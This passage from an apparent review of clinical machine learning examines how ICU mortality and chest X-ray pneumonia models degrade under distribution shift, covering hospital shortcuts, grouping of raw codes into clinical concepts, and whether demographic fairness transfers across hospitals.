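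In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) obtained the real years of 21,877 patient stays and used the first 24 hours of each stay to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care. For each year from 2003, they trained models on all earlier years and tested them on that year. One set of models used 181 raw measurements, each under its own code. The other set used the same measurements after experts had grouped them into 68 clinical concepts, with both heart-rate codes in one column, for example, and three kinds of glucose test in another.

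| Model | Average AUC, raw | Average AUC, grouped | Largest drop, raw | Largest drop, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a similar network that handles missing values) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The drops are from the first test year to the worst later year. Grouping made every model more accurate on average and more stable, although the LSTM still lost 0.13. With raw measurements, most models were slow to recover after 2008, even though Nestor and colleagues retrained them every year. Mixing the years together would have hidden much of the problem, since it gave the random forest an AUC of 0.82 on raw data instead of 0.76. An automatic grouping based on the measurements' written descriptions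 helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but didn't help the other two models recover.

The grouping counts as causal knowledge only in a weak sense. The experts knew that the hospital had changed how it recorded heart rates and that heart rates themselves had not changed, which fits the idea of a system made of separate mechanisms. But they didn't sort the measurements into causes and effects of illness, and they kept both. They could match codes by meaning without a causal graph. A model restricted to the causes of death would have failed just as badly if it had relied on the old codes, because those columns were empty after the change. Nestor and colleagues describe their method as complementary to two earlier methods for distribution shift, one of which estimates causal features, because neither handles the mapping between record systems.

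### Hospital marks in chest X-rays

Chest X-rays are a closer match to the example of cows on grass. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three American sources. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network. The table gives the AUC of neural networks trained to detect pneumonia.

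| Training data | New X-rays from the same source | X-rays from Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The AUC of 0.931 is misleading. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases in the combined data, and NIH supplied 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, using no other information, gives an AUC of 0.861. Within each hospital, the jointly trained network scored only 0.805 and 0.733, about the same as the networks trained on that hospital alone. Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each, partly from the labels that mark the left or right side of the body.

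Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by building training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and varying only how common pneumonia was at each. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from the training hospitals. When it was about ten times as common at one of them, the AUC on the two training hospitals combined rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. This is good evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut. As with the coloured digits in DomainBed, changing the training data was enough to remove the benefit of using the shortcut.

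The jointly trained network had the largest shift gap but also the highest AUC on the Indiana data, perhaps because it had more training data. The Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, so the ranking of the three networks there is uncertain.

Other researchers describe similar shortcuts. *Drop the shortcuts* cites 2021 work by DeGrave and colleagues on models that may detect COVID-19 from tokens in the X-ray image. *The Case for Local AI Development*, which discusses screening former miners in southern Africa for lung disease, warns that models can rely on marks left by imaging devices.

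### Removing demographic shortcuts

A network can also infer a patient's age, sex and race from an X-ray. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether removing this information makes models fairer at the original hospital and elsewhere. They trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from Boston, using ordinary training and five alternatives, including Group DRO and DANN. For most diseases, they measured fairness by comparing the share of ill patients a model missed in different groups.

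At the original hospital, the share of enlarged hearts that a model with ordinary training missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. The alternatives, Group DRO and DANN, could close this gap with a similar overall AUC. In some tasks, however, such as identifying X-rays with no abnormality, networks with smaller fairness gaps tended to have larger differences between groups in how well the predicted probabilities matched the actual frequencies.

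Yang and colleagues then tested the same networks on X-rays from other hospitals. Networks with a higher overall AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher one elsewhere, but fairness in Boston didn't reliably predict fairness elsewhere. The team correlated the fairness gaps in Boston with those elsewhere for 16 combinations of disease and demographic attribute. The correlation was negative in five, positive but below 0.5 in three, and at least 0.5 in the other eight. It was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs paired with age, but −0.50 for a collapsed lung paired with the combination of sex and race. In the five negative cases, a hospital that chose the fairest network on its own data would tend to choose one that was less fair elsewhere.

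This may be because predictions that match across groups don't guarantee invariance, as Veitch and colleagues point out. A network's errors may balance between groups at one hospital but not at another. The other hospitals also differed from Boston in their images and in how common the diseases were.

More encouragingly, the networks whose internal features contained the least demographic information were often the fairest at new hospitals. This supports removing demographic shortcuts, but it is a pattern across many trained networks and doesn't guarantee that any one of them will be fair. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a large pretrained model also missed disease more often in some groups, including Black and female patients, and that the gaps between groups were larger for the model than for radiologists.

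### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have published a prospective study comparing a causally designed clinical model with an ordinary one at new hospitals. Retrospective comparisons of this kind from 2025 and 2026 are also hard to find. The studies above all used past records, as did the pneumonia project's follow-up, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005).

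Cooper and colleagues outlined a suitable trial in 1997, in which randomly chosen doctors would have access to a model when deciding where to treat pneumonia patients. The model would succeed if those doctors treated more patients at home and their patients did at least as well as other doctors' patients. A third group of doctors could use a second model built from the same records, so that the trial also compared a causal design with an ordinary one. A hospital could compare the predictions alone by running both models in the background and checking them against patients' outcomes before and after a change in policy.

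Such a comparison would need a large shift or very many patients. Cooper and colleagues estimated how many cases would be needed to distinguish logistic regression's error rate from those of the other methods. Their estimates ranged from 27,419 to about 2.6 million for patients like those in the training data. A large shift would probably reduce these numbers, since Kostin and colleagues' results imply that larger differences in error take fewer examples to detect.

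Well-known failures can't show how often causal methods would have helped. Suppose 100 hospitals use ordinary models, and five of the models fail because of a shortcut that a causal model would have avoided. Reports of those five failures would all favour the causal model, even if it predicted less accurately at the other 95 hospitals. Zech and colleagues' study is less selective because it reports every comparison between its sources. Performance was significantly worse at the outside hospital in three of the five comparisons, but the study didn't include a causal model. Nastl and Hardt took their health tasks from existing datasets rather than reports of failure, and causal columns had no advantage in accuracy on those tasks.
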